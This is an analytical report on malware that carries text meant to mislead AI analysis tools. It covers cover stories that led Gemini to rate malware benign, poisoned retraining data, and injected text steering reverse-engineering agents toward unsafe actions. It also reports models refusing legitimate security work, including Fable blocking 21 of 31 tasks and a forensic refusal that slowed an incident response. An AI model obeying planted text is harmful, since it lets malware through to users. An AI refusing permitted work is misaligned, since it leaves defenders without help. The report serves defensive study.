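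Detectors also need regular updates to keep up with new malware, and these updates can undo their protection against evasion. When McFadden and colleagues updated a hardened detector in the usual way, by labelling a selection of new files and training on them, it became better at recognising new malware but easier to evade. They avoided this loss by including adversarial training in each update.

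Retraining can even help an attacker if the labels are wrong. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labeled "harmless" to a classifier's training data. These files made up 0.5% of the data, but the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A vendor that automatically trains on incoming files could make this mistake without noticing, because its detector would label any malware that evades it as harmless.

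## Controlled tests against language-model analysis

Researchers need repeated runs and a clear definition of success to measure how often text inside a sample changes a language model's conclusion, because the model's answer can vary from run to run and some runs produce no usable verdict. A classifier gives the same file the same score every time, so researchers can see exactly which change pushed the score below the threshold.

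Such text can change the model's conclusion. Published success rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the text, the model and what the researchers counted.

### Text from real malware

In October 2026, Fetterman described 84 samples from four malware families, including FRUITSHELL, that Cisco Talos had collected since January 2025. All four families carry text meant to influence AI analysis. In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

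This is the most direct figure for text that malware authors wrote themselves, but it covers only the best techniques, so the average across all techniques was presumably lower. Readers also cannot tell from the figure which models and prompts were used, how many runs there were, or how success was defined.

A success rate is more precise when it is based on more runs. If 7 of 20 runs succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 18% to 57%. With 70 successes in 200 runs, it would extend only from about 29% to 42%. Choosing the best of several techniques also tends to inflate a result based on few runs, because that technique may have scored highest by chance.

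The 35% success rate includes any outcome in the attacker's favour, which could be a clean verdict, a refusal or a lower severity rating. A security product may handle each of these differently, so the 35% is not the share of such malware that would get past a product.

At a success rate of 35%, two independent attempts would both fail about 42% of the time, so Skynet's failure against two models is consistent with that rate.

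### The same file through different interfaces

JFrog tested several AI services on one file from the Shai-Hulud campaign. The file opened with text resembling classified weapons documents. Results varied even between two ways of using the same model.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode JFrog tried | A guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | A guardrail blocked the analysis |
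| Gemini, as a chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Read the whole file and flagged both the planted text and the hidden code |

Gemini's chatbot and programming interface could give different results because they are separate products built around a model. The provider can give each a different guardrail, or make the same guardrail more sensitive in one. The two products may also add different instructions to the prompt or pass the file to the model in different ways. JFrog attributes the split to the guardrails, not to differences in the models' ability. JFrog ran the local copy of Qwen on its own computer, without a provider's guardrail.

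An informal check in a chatbot can therefore be misleading. Someone who pasted this file into Gemini's chatbot would have concluded that Gemini could recognise the malware, but a scanner using Gemini's API would have received no analysis.

JFrog's comparison cannot produce a success rate, because it involved only one file. A different planted text, or the same text in front of different code, might have set off other guardrails or none. The share of set-ups in which the analysis was blocked is not a reliable success rate either, because Claude's guardrail reacted in every mode. Adding more ways of using Claude would have raised that share without any change in the attack.

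The weapons text also may not have caused every block. JFrog explains that guardrails can react to malware as well as to weapons, so some services might have refused the malicious code on its own. JFrog does not report testing the same file without that text.

### Refusals without an attack

Language models sometimes refuse security work even when nobody has tried to make them refuse. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* reported an evaluation of Anthropic and OpenAI models in 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models had to examine about 80,000 log records and judge whether the records came from a real network or a simulation. The task did not involve malware with planted text.

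The researchers planned five rounds for each combination, with four separate reviewers per round. All four used the same model, but their prompts gave them different roles, such as threat hunter or network analyst. A round counted only if all four produced valid reports, and the researchers allowed a limited number of retries.

The most extreme result came from early tests of Anthropic's Fable, in which safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. This happened even though the account belonged to a programme that relaxes safeguards for security professionals. Cisco Talos then left Fable out of the main comparison. If the logs had contained an attacker's text, a tester without a comparison run might have attributed the 68% block rate to that text.

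More reasoning also led to more blocked responses from Claude Sonnet 5, with none at the low and medium settings, one at high, four at the next setting and five at the maximum. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke the required output format in 10 of 27 attempts at the high setting and 15 of 29 at the maximum, but never at low or medium. A scanner that requires fixed fields would have received nothing usable from those attempts either.

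Even valid answers varied considerably. One combination's scores ranged from 70.25 to 89.50 on a 100-point scale across five rounds with identical data. The threat hunter role typically produced scores five points higher than the detection engineer role, with all else equal. A test of planted text must separate the text's effect from this ordinary variation.

Refusals can also delay a real investigation. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its systems in July 2026. Its main cloud-based model refused the forensic request, so the company switched to an open-weight model, which slowed its response.

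### Commands and cover stories

Most of the texts in 2025 malware either told the model to abandon its task or claimed that the code was safe. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in effect between giving a model orders and giving it a believable explanation.

The researchers began with 50 malicious Windows programs from a public malware collection. Their software extracted information from each program, such as its text strings and the system functions it calls, and sent a structured summary to a language model. The model could rate each program "benign", "unknown", "suspicious" or "malicious". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the programs "malicious" before any text was planted in them, and the researchers used those 35 to measure the attack.

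When the researchers added direct commands to the 35 programs, Gemini rated none of the programs as benign. They then replaced the commands with a cover story in which the program was part of a legitimate security product and its suspicious functions had innocent purposes. Gemini then rated 30 of the 35 as benign. The researchers also tried an adapted story on 40 malicious Linux programs.

| Model | Windows programs rated benign | Windows programs rated below malicious | Linux programs rated benign | Linux programs rated below malicious |
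|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Claiming that a program is a security product works because security software also watches other programs, records activity and starts automatically, so the claim gives the model an innocent explanation for the same behavior. In an earlier comparison on Gemini, a vague claim that the program was an academic sample produced benign verdicts for 14 of the 35 files, while a version of the security product claim produced them for 29. The security product claim fit the Linux programs less well because they looked more like software for hijacking connected devices.

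The text embedded in the earlier malware may therefore work poorly. Skynet's text is a command, and FRUITSHELL's comment describes a prime number generator that does not exist. In small pilot tests, Choi and colleagues found that a model could treat evidence contradicting a file's description of itself as a sign that the file was disguised.

The figures for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are less certain than those for Gemini. The 35 programs were those that Gemini had rated malicious, so a program that another model had already rated suspicious before the change could still count as a downgrade. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both before and after the change. If some of those were among the 35, the attack caused fewer than 25 downgrades. Some of the real downgrades could still help an attacker, since analysts often examine files rated malicious first.

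The researchers called each model only once per file, although a later repeat on Gemini gave 29 benign verdicts instead of 30. A prompt that warned the model not to trust claims inside the file reduced the number of benign verdicts to 15. The researchers designed the changes to leave the malware's behaviour intact but did not run the altered programs to check that it was. They also built their own analysis system, so the results are second-level evidence.

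The changes also helped some programs evade Windows Defender, which does not interpret the story. It had detected 39 of the 50 original programs but missed 10 of those after the change, probably because the added material altered the features it matches. A tester who submitted such files to a commercial product could therefore believe they had deceived its language model when its ordinary detection had failed.

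False explanations can also mislead language-model systems that look for security flaws. In a separate work also named *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four such systems on 125 real-world flaws, using an attacker that adapted to the systems' answers. The attacker misled the systems more than 90% of the time.

### Misleading an agent during the analysis

When a model chooses which tools to run, text planted in a program can divert the investigation before the model reaches a verdict. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, measured this with pairs of specially written programs. Both programs in each pair behaved the same way in the relevant checks, but one contained text meant to make the model propose an unsafe action.

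Two models examined 20 such programs with and without the text, giving 40 cases of each kind. They proposed the unsafe action in 35 of the cases with the text and in none of the others, which shows that the text caused the proposals. When the software presented the program's contents only as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the models still made 15 unsafe proposals.

A single planted sentence can also look like several pieces of evidence, because one tool may list it among the program's text strings, another may show it in decompiled code, and a third may include it in a summary. Santos-Grueiro had the models draft reports and applied a rule that accepted a claim if enough suitable records supported it. The rule accepted 23 of 40 false claims because it counted several records from one source as separate support.

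In another test with three real analysis tools, the same rule accepted all 32 false claims when the drafts combined the tools' output. Santos-Grueiro also checked single-tool drafts for eight of the programs, and none had enough apparent support for the rule to accept it. Using more tools can therefore make a false conclusion look better supported if the software does not track where each record came from.

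These results show how an analysis can go wrong, but they don't measure how often real malware succeeds. The programs were synthetic, and making an unsafe proposal is different from judging a program to be clean. One attack scenario with the real tools produced no unsafe proposals.

*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) describes a method closer to Gaslight's fake error messages. Text in a compiled program is meant to convince the model that the decompiler's real output contains errors and to make the model analyse a false version instead. The target was an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, so the attack might work less well on a larger one.

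Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, examined ways to detect such text in a decompiler's output and ways to disguise it from the detectors. According to Santos-Grueiro, they used 20 generated programs and found ways past both a pattern-based filter and a neural classifier. Automatic filters may therefore miss some planted text, despite Fetterman's point that it is always detectable because it has to be readable.

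### Why results date quickly

Each result applies to one version of a model, behind one guardrail, on one date. JFrog expects its findings to change as vendors adjust their guardrails. Cisco Talos warns that providers often update models quietly, which can subtly change how the models behave. It recommends that organisations measure how often their models refuse, to help them notice such changes.

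The highest rate in Choi and colleagues' experiment, 86%, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. The two other models never returned a benign verdict. Gemini's rate can't be assumed to hold for language models in general, or for later versions of Gemini, since providers replace their models.

Newer models may be harder to deceive, but malware may find it easier to trigger guardrails that stop their analysis. Cisco Talos observes that guardrails have grown more restrictive as models have improved at security work, and Fable's blocked attempts fit this pattern. If the trend continues, a test that counts only how often models call malware clean will show improvement even as more analyses end without a verdict.

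Choi and colleagues fixed their cover story before the evaluation and gave each file one attempt. An attacker with access to the same model could revise a failed story until it worked, so a low success rate for a fixed story is not a reliable upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### Counting wrong verdicts, refusals and incomplete readings

Any planted text needs to be tested like Gaslight's messages, by comparing results with and without it. The tester should run both versions through the interface the real scanner uses and record the date, model version, prompt and reasoning setting.

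Each run should then count as a correct verdict, a wrong verdict, a refusal or an incomplete reading. Cisco Talos notes that a model's refusal and a guardrail's block have the same immediate effect on the user. Recording them separately still helps, because another interface to the same model may have a different guardrail.

A tester can find incomplete readings by checking how much of the file the software sent to the model and comparing the functions in the model's answer with the full list in the program. A statement in the answer that the model read the whole file is not enough evidence that it did.

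Test runs without a usable answer should still count toward the total. Santos-Grueiro records an outcome as missing, not safe, if the response does not show whether the attack worked, and includes technical failures in the total. Choi and colleagues treat "unknown" as a separate verdict but rank it closer to benign than to suspicious, because it triggers no immediate action. That ranking would be wrong for a system that sends every unanswered case to a person.

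In an invented example, a researcher submits one malicious file 100 times without planted text and 100 times with it.

| Outcome | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious verdict | 84 | 50 |
| Clean verdict after reading the whole file | 5 | 15 |
| Clean verdict after reading part of the file | 3 | 10 |
| Refusal or guardrail block | 8 | 25 |

With the text, the model returns a clean verdict in 25 of 100 runs and refuses to answer in another 25. Excluding the refusals raises the success rate to 33% (25 of 75). A scanner that treats a missing answer as a pass would let the file through in 50 runs. Without the text, the model returns a clean verdict in 8 runs, and the same scanner would let the file through in 16. The text therefore adds 17 percentage points for a scanner that requires a clean verdict and 34 for one that also accepts a missing answer.

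## Counts across many samples: how common evasion is

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much malware tries to evade AI, or for how often it succeeds outside a laboratory. Three security companies have published counts that a reader could mistake for such a figure. Fetterman, of Cisco Talos, counted samples with text addressed to AI analysis tools. Unit 42, at Palo Alto Networks, counted malware with any connection to AI. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a year of customers' security cases that involved AI.

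| Source | What it counted | Period | Result | Attempts to evade AI detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetterman | Samples with text for AI analysis tools | January 2025 to July 2026 | 84 samples in four families | All 84 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Files with any connection to AI | Endpoint records from December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 files seen on customers' machines | Not counted |
| Sophos | Customers' cases involving AI | July 2025 to June 2026 | 34 of 86 tagged cases confirmed, plus four added later | One case, against products that contain AI |

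Only Fetterman's count is about evasion of AI, and it gives the number of samples found, not their share of all malware.

### Text addressed to AI tools

The 84 samples come from CAIRN, a toolkit for finding AI-related malware. CAIRN searches information about files, such as their text strings, sandbox records and antivirus labels, without downloading the files (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems.

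One of the four families is FRUITSHELL, the reverse shell with a comment describing it as harmless. Cisco Talos calls the other three PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. As with Hades, one author can produce many samples, so the number of families is a better guide than the number of samples to how many authors have tried this.

FRUITSHELL's comment has also spread to other people's malware. Fetterman found the nine word-for-word copies over the 15 months after someone first uploaded the script to VirusTotal. The four or more actors responsible must have copied the comment, since nobody would independently invent the same false claim about prime numbers. Their malware ranges from simple scripts to ROZESHELL, an advanced collection. ROZESHELL is not one of the four families, so the 84 may not include every sample Cisco Talos knew of that contains such text.

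Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that Cisco Talos traced one such text to a named instructor in authorised attack testing. The text, which is probably the same comment, then appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. The 12-month and 15-month figures could both be right, because the first is counted from that confirmed use and the second from the upload to VirusTotal.

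The copying does not show that the comment works, because an attacker can add it without testing it. In the notes to *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, a Beers with Talos podcast episode with Fetterman, Cisco Talos acknowledges that it takes more investigation to establish whether AI in malware works.

A search for known kinds of text also tends to miss other kinds, even though the text has to stay readable. The most effective text in Choi and colleagues' experiment described the malware as part of a security product. A filter for text addressed to an AI could miss it, because it did not need to address one. An exact search for FRUITSHELL's comment would likewise miss reworded versions.

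Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) found in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* that the service received about a million new files a day in late 2021, and that at least four antivirus engines flagged 41% of them on the first scan. By a rough calculation, VirusTotal would receive about 240 million malicious files in 19 months at that rate, and 84 samples would be about one in three million. The true share is probably higher, since CAIRN cannot find text that its filters do not recognise.

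### Malware with any connection to AI

Unit 42 collected its 405 files from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto Networks' sandbox service. It included any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding. The files included ransomware that used a language model to carry out an attack and a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name. Palo Alto Networks does not report how many of the files tried to mislead an AI detector.

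The researchers then looked for the 405 files in records from customers' computers and found 12, or 3%. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent to the sandbox found about 15 to 20.

Both sets of records end in June 2025, more than a year before the report appeared in August 2026, so they could not include files that first circulated in between. Unit 42 does not say how many of the 405 files are that recent. If 100 were, the share of the remaining files found on customers' computers would be 12 of 305, or 3.9%. The records also end before Hades, GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight became known.

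Eight of the 12 files are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 mentions seven versions in its text but lists eight hashes, and the total of 12 requires eight. The developer compiled the seven versions within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 sees this pace as a sign of AI-assisted development, but a programmer can easily compile several versions in an afternoon.

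FunkSec tries to evade detection by switching off Windows Defender, rather than by causing any model in it to misclassify the malware. Switching off the product would work just as well against antivirus software without AI.

The other four files are Recipe Lister, which G DATA calls TamperedChef; a backdoor disguised as a Dropbox installer; a program that steals information; and a fake component of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included the fake component because attackers distributed it alongside AI-branded bait, though SecurityWeek notes that the component's behaviour did not depend on AI. Unit 42 does not describe any text written for AI readers in the 12 files.

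Recipe Lister alone set off more than 9,600 alerts, so the share of files found is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Unit 42 also cites the program as evidence that AI brands attract victims, but people who installed it may simply have wanted recipes. It posed as a recipe finder, and Trend Micro describes it as an application for managing recipes whose name matches its function.

Most malware in public collections never appears on the computers of any one company's customers. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared a year of VirusTotal uploads with records from tens of millions of Windows devices running one vendor's antivirus product. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the malicious files appeared in both, depending on how many detections a file needed to count as malicious. Unit 42 nevertheless calls the gap between 405 and 12 the most important number in its analysis, and the headline of Kovacs's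 article presented the findings as being about AI malware's "success rate".

Unit 42's 3% is therefore not unusually low. It also does not show that AI-related malware spreads better than other malware, because the two figures come from different companies, years and search methods.

### Customers' cases involving AI

Sophos reviewed cases from its managed detection service, whose staff monitor customers' systems and investigate suspicious activity. Of the 86 cases it had tagged as involving AI, only 34 involved an attacker who used or exploited AI. In another 25, a developer's legitimate AI tool had set off a behavioural alarm. The remaining 27 contained an AI-related keyword that had nothing to do with the incident.

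Sophos then added four cases its analysts had found in other investigations, for a total of 38. In 30 of these, attackers offered fake AI software, most often under the name of Anthropic's Claude.

Sophos classes 35 of the 38 cases as "malicious targeting of AI", by which it means the abuse of AI products and brands rather than attacks on AI detectors. A fake Claude installer, for example, deceives the person who downloads it. Only one case, the criminal test lab, is mainly about evading detection.

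In the other three cases, attackers used AI themselves. One was the test lab, another was a ransomware attack with circumstantial signs of AI-written code, and the third was a remote-control program whose development history lists Claude as a contributor. All three were among the cases that analysts added by hand, so the tags had missed every case of this kind in the final count.

Sophos does not say how many cases its service handled that year, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 38. A script like FRUITSHELL also does not clearly fit any of Sophos's categories. An analyst who handled one as an ordinary reverse shell might never give it an AI tag.

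### What vendors and public collections miss

A security company's casework starts when someone notices something. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a study of techniques in published threat reports, acknowledges that attackers may have used others that nobody detected or reported. Casework can also miss activity on devices the company doesn't monitor. The attacker with the remote-control program got in through a device that Sophos was not monitoring, and set off Sophos's protections only after moving to monitored devices.

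A vendor can still measure some of its misses later. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one vendor's records of about a million program runs on real computers. The malicious programs in those records had got past the vendor's defences and infected the computers.

Kaya and colleagues tested three machine-learning methods that detect about 95% of malware in a sandbox when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. On the records from real computers, detection fell to about 17% for models trained on sandbox data and 49% for models trained on data from real computers. Part of the drop occurred because earlier layers of the product had already removed the programs that were easy to classify. The researchers did not examine whether any of the malware's authors meant to mislead an AI. Their results do show how much a detection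 rate can depend on whether the test includes malware that was previously missed.

Public collections contain many files that nobody used in an attack. Unit 42 found that many of its 405 files came from researchers, or from security teams checking whether their products detected malware they had read about. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that malware developers also test their work on VirusTotal, often submitting a program and revising it until no engine detects it. Unit 42's total counts unique hashes, so repeated uploads of an identical file do not inflate it, but every altered copy adds one.

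The same collections lack most of the malware that vendors detect. The antivirus vendor in van Liebergen and colleagues' study had detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in the year of VirusTotal data. The researchers checked a random million of these files and found that 89.1% had never been uploaded to VirusTotal. A search of VirusTotal could therefore miss even widespread evasive malware.

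Collections built from published reports are even more selective. *MOTIF* (2021) presents 3,095 samples from such reports and acknowledges that they represent the malware security organisations consider most important, not what people encounter every day. Counting only files that antivirus engines flag also biases a collection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that the mix of app stores in a collection of Android apps changes with the number of detections required. In a study of evasion, requiring detections would remove the files that evade detection best.

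All three companies also sell protection against the malware they count. At both the beginning and end of its report, Palo Alto Networks lists products that block it. Sophos advises organisations to close gaps in monitoring first. Reporting many attempts and few successes makes such products seem both necessary and effective. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them without the companies' records.

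### Unit 42's claim that AI does not evade detection

Unit 42 concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection" and that it changes how the code is written, not how it executes. The 12 files found on customers' computers give this some support, because all 12 had set off an alert. The researchers searched for known malware in records of what had been on those computers, so they could also have found a file that had never set one off.

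However, the study could include only files that someone had already recognised as malware. Malware that nobody had recognised would be missing from the 405, and so would an altered copy with a different hash.

Twelve files are also too few for a general conclusion. A product that missed 20% of such malware would detect every file in a random sample of 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Since eight of the files are versions of FunkSec, the 12 files are closer to five independent tests, and the same product would pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

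It is also unclear whether the product always acted before the malware started running. Palo Alto Networks says it blocked every sample headed for a customer, but in its account of FunkSec it says only that the product raised an alert for every version that executed, and an alert can come after a program has started running.

As a general statement about AI, the claim conflicts with Unit 42's own JavaScript experiment, in which the company's classifier mislabeled scripts that a language model had rewritten without changing what they did. AI also affects more than how malware is written. HONESTCUE, for example, requests part of its code from Gemini while running.

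The evidence shows only that Palo Alto Networks' product detected the 12 known AI-related files that reached its customers in the seven months to June 2025. This has no bearing on whether text like FRUITSHELL's comment misleads language models.

### How to measure a real rate

A useful study would measure how often malware on people's computers contains an attempt to mislead AI and how often the attempt succeeds. To measure either rate, researchers would need to sample from all the files that reach those computers, including those the security product classified as harmless. The vendor would have to keep each file and the verdict each component of the product gave at the time.

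Analysts who did not know those verdicts would then examine the files some months later, when more is known about them. The delay matters because detectors often miss a file at first and flag it later. Van Liebergen and colleagues identified 600,000 files that no engine on VirusTotal detected at first but at least four detected later, after a median of seven days. By grouping similar files, they also found 190,000 that still had no detections but were probably malicious, because most files in their groups were malicious.

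Attempts to mislead AI may be so rare that a random sample would contain none. Researchers could instead search all the files with two different methods and use the overlap to estimate how many attempts both missed. Suppose a phrase search finds 60 attempts, a second method finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The second method found half of the first method's 60, so it probably found about half of all attempts, which would make the total about 100. Together the two methods found 80, leaving about 20 that neither found. The estimate would be too low if some attempts were hard for both methods to find.

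Researchers would measure whether an evasion attempt succeeded by comparing the complete product's decisions with and without it, then checking the original records to see whether the file had got through on a real computer. Kaya and colleagues recommend collecting data to test a whole detection pipeline. They could not run such a test because they found fewer than 10% of their programs in public sources. The study would therefore need several vendors to share their files and let independent researchers choose the sample.

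## Defences the reports recommend, and the evidence for them

Four recommendations recur in reports on malware that contains text aimed at AI models, and JFrog makes all four in its account of the Shai-Hulud sample. The reports advise analysts to keep a sample's contents separate from the model's instructions, to pass a sample to another method or a person if the model refuses to analyse it, to keep using detection methods that don't rely on AI, and to treat text aimed at an AI model as a sign of malice. The usual advice for classifiers is to retrain them on altered malware, which protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training.

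Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of one defence at a time, and some comes from systems that do not analyse malware.

### Keeping the sample separate from the instructions

Language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they examine, so developers can try to mark the boundary in the prompt. JFrog recommends putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything inside is material to examine. Fetterman likewise wants tools to treat text in a sample "as evidence, never as instruction".

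The best published result for this kind of marking comes from outside malware analysis. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted digital investigations, cites a 2024 study by Hines and colleagues of spotlighting, a method in which software marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, much as macOS.Gaslight imitated the markers of analysis software. A new, unpredictable marker for each file would make imitation harder.

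A warning in the prompt is much less effective against false claims. When Choi and colleagues added one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of malicious programs it rated benign fell by only about half, and the number it rated below "malicious" fell from 31 to 22 of 35. A warning to be sceptical does not supply the facts needed to check false information such as their security-product cover story. The test included only malicious programs, so it could not show whether the warning would cause false alarms about genuine security products.

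Some false claims fail even without a defence. In a 2026 test by Thornton, also cited in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' result, because their cover story gave suspicious functions an innocent purpose, whereas an audit claim does not explain why a program records keystrokes, for example.

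Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check a program's claims about itself before the model reads them. If a program names a well-known security company as its maker, the software can check for a valid digital signature from that company and compare the file's size and version with the real product's. The model would then see whether each claim was verified, unverified or contradicted. The researchers did not test this proposal. A valid signature would not prove a program harmless, since many EvilAI applications had one.

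Another approach is to remove the planted text. In *PromptArmor* (2025), one language model looks for injected instructions, and software deletes them before a second model reads the rest. A malware scanner would need to keep a record of the deleted text as evidence. The first model also has to read the attacker's words, so its own guardrail could stop the analysis.

Marking the text does not solve the problem of guardrails, since text about weapons could set one off from inside a marked block too.

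### Sending refusals to another method or a person

JFrog calls a refusal a "null result", which should send the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. The scanner therefore needs a separate outcome for files without a verdict. This outcome should also cover timeouts, replies in the wrong format and incomplete readings, since an attacker can try to cause any of them.

Retrying the same model through another interface may also fail, as it would have with Claude in JFrog's comparison, so the fallback needs a different guardrail or none.

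Human review is slower than automated detection, and Cisco Talos warns in a newsletter that the delay may give an attacker time to complete the attack. ESET says attackers could also deliberately steer AI agents towards actions that require human review. A scanner can hold each file until the review is over, but this also delays legitimate software.

### Keeping static, sandbox and behavioural detection

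According to JFrog, the signs that exposed the Shai-Hulud sample could be detected without AI. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and should not need to run anything. The planted text did not hide that the package ran a script during installation, executed a large obfuscated string, and required Bun, which was out of place in such a package.

Malware written with a language model's help can behave just as conspicuously as other malware. The FunkSec ransomware that Unit 42 examined switched off Windows Defender, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and replaced the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note.

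A case from 2022 shows that a detector with several components can catch attacks that evade one of them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes phishing websites found in the logs of a commercial detector that used machine learning. The attackers had altered company logos and evaded the model that detects imitations of well-known brands, but other components still flagged the sites. Although the case concerns websites rather than malware, it is rare evidence of attackers evading one AI component of a deployed product.

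Other methods also have gaps. Static engines missed macOS.Gaslight at first, and behavioural models that did well in a sandbox did much worse on Kaya and colleagues' records from infected computers. One change can also defeat two methods for different reasons. Choi and colleagues' alterations, for example, misled Gemini and also hid some programs from Windows Defender.

### An invented example with two detectors

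Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a scanner. Its language model flags 850, labels 50 as clean and refuses to analyse 100. If the software treats a refusal as clean, 150 files get through, a miss rate of 15%. If a person reviews the refused files and recognises 90 of them as malicious, 60 get through, or 6%.

The company then adds a behavioural detector that examines every file and misses 200 of the 1,000 when used alone. A file now gets through only if both stages miss it:

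P(both miss) = P(first stage misses) × P(second detector misses, given that the first stage missed)

The last term is 20%, the second detector's ordinary miss rate, if the errors are independent, and higher if they are correlated. In the last row of the table, the second detector misses half of the files that got past the first stage. It still misses 200 files overall, but more of them are files that the first stage also missed.

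| Detection | Missed if refusals count as clean | Missed if a person reviews refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 150 (15%) | 60 (6%) |
| With a second detector, independent errors | 30 (3%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| With a second detector, correlated errors | 75 (7.5%) | 30 (3%) |

A buyer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 12 missed files in the reviewed system, but the real number could be 30. The buyer can find the real number only by running both detectors on the same files and counting the ones that both miss.

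Suppose attackers add text that raises refusals from 100 to 400, all for files that the model would otherwise have flagged. Without the second detector, a scanner that treats refusals as clean misses 450 files. With human review at the same 90% success rate, it misses 90 files.

Reviewing refused files takes time. If the model also refuses 1% of 100,000 harmless files, the reviewer has 1,400 files to examine, which takes about 117 hours at five minutes each. It therefore makes sense to send refused files to a sandbox or another model first and give the reviewer only the cases that remain unclear.

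### Treating text for an AI as a sign of malice

Programs have little reason to contain messages that discourage analysis. JFrog argues that such a message is informative whatever the model concludes about the rest of the file. Koi's engine used this clue when it flagged the npm package that contained a hidden sentence, and Claude Opus 4.7 also used it in Choi and colleagues' experiment. When Claude kept a malicious verdict, its explanation included the point that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to analysts.

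Planted text often fails, and if it also makes the file easy for defenders to find, attackers may do better to leave it out.

However, harmless files can also contain such text. Researchers quote it in articles, and developers need it in test files for their scanners. MITRE's catalogue reproduces Skynet's message in full, so a rule that searches for the message would flag the catalogue. Many software projects also include instructions for AI coding assistants, so a sentence addressed to an AI is not suspicious by itself.

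A language model may be no better than a fixed rule at telling these uses apart. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) argues that defences can learn superficial cues, and it tests whether models that classify prompts as injections are biased towards trigger words. A scanner with this bias could mistake an article about prompt injection for an attack.

Because real attempts are rare, even a very accurate rule would produce mostly false alarms. In late 2021, VirusTotal received roughly 590,000 new files a day that fewer than four antivirus engines flagged. If all of these were harmless and a rule wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce about 3,400 false alarms in 19 months. Cisco Talos found 84 samples with such text over a period of that length. A match is therefore a good reason to examine a file more closely, but not to block it automatically. A matching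 sentence is more suspicious in an unused variable of an installable plugin than in a folder of test files.

### Is planted text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that text meant to influence an AI "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". The text does have to be in a form the model can interpret when the model receives it, but it doesn't have to be readable in the original file. Some analysis tools decode hidden strings before passing them to a model, and an AI agent may decode them itself. A search of the original file could therefore miss a message that the model later receives in readable form.

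MITRE records two demonstrations that used hidden text against other kinds of AI tools. In one, Pillar Security hid instructions to coding assistants in Unicode characters that a person reviewing the file cannot see. In the other, a PDF contained an encoded command and a request for Claude to decode it, and Claude ran the result. Software can still look for such hidden text, and GitHub added a warning about hidden Unicode text after the first demonstration.

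Defenders should therefore search the exact text that is about to enter the prompt, and repeat the search whenever a tool decodes something new.

The second part of Fetterman's argument is weaker, because a detector can process a text without identifying its purpose. An attacker can defeat a search for an exact phrase by rewording it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes DataSentinel, which gives a model an instruction and flags any input that makes the model stop following it. Detection then depends less on the attacker's wording. But DataSentinel does not flag a false claim that contains no instruction, because the model keeps following the instruction it was given.

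Choi and colleagues' cover story is of this kind. Anyone can read it, but to recognise it as false, a detector has to establish what the program really does, which is the problem the scanner was meant to solve.

### How MITRE classifies Skynet

Shared records help defenders compare cases, but their labels can make an attempt look more successful than it was. MITRE added Skynet to *ATLAS* in December 2025 as an "Incident", the same category as the phishing websites that misled a commercial detector. MITRE labels demonstrations by researchers "Exercise". Skynet fits "Incident" in that an unknown person made it and researchers found it in the wild, but it has no known victim.

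The full entry qualifies the label. It calls Skynet a prototype and divides its operation into eight steps, from writing the prompt to sending out stolen files. Notes on the steps record that the injection failed in Check Point Research's tests and that the program never sent the files anywhere. Anyone who counts incidents in the catalogue without reading these notes would give Skynet the same weight as a successful attack.

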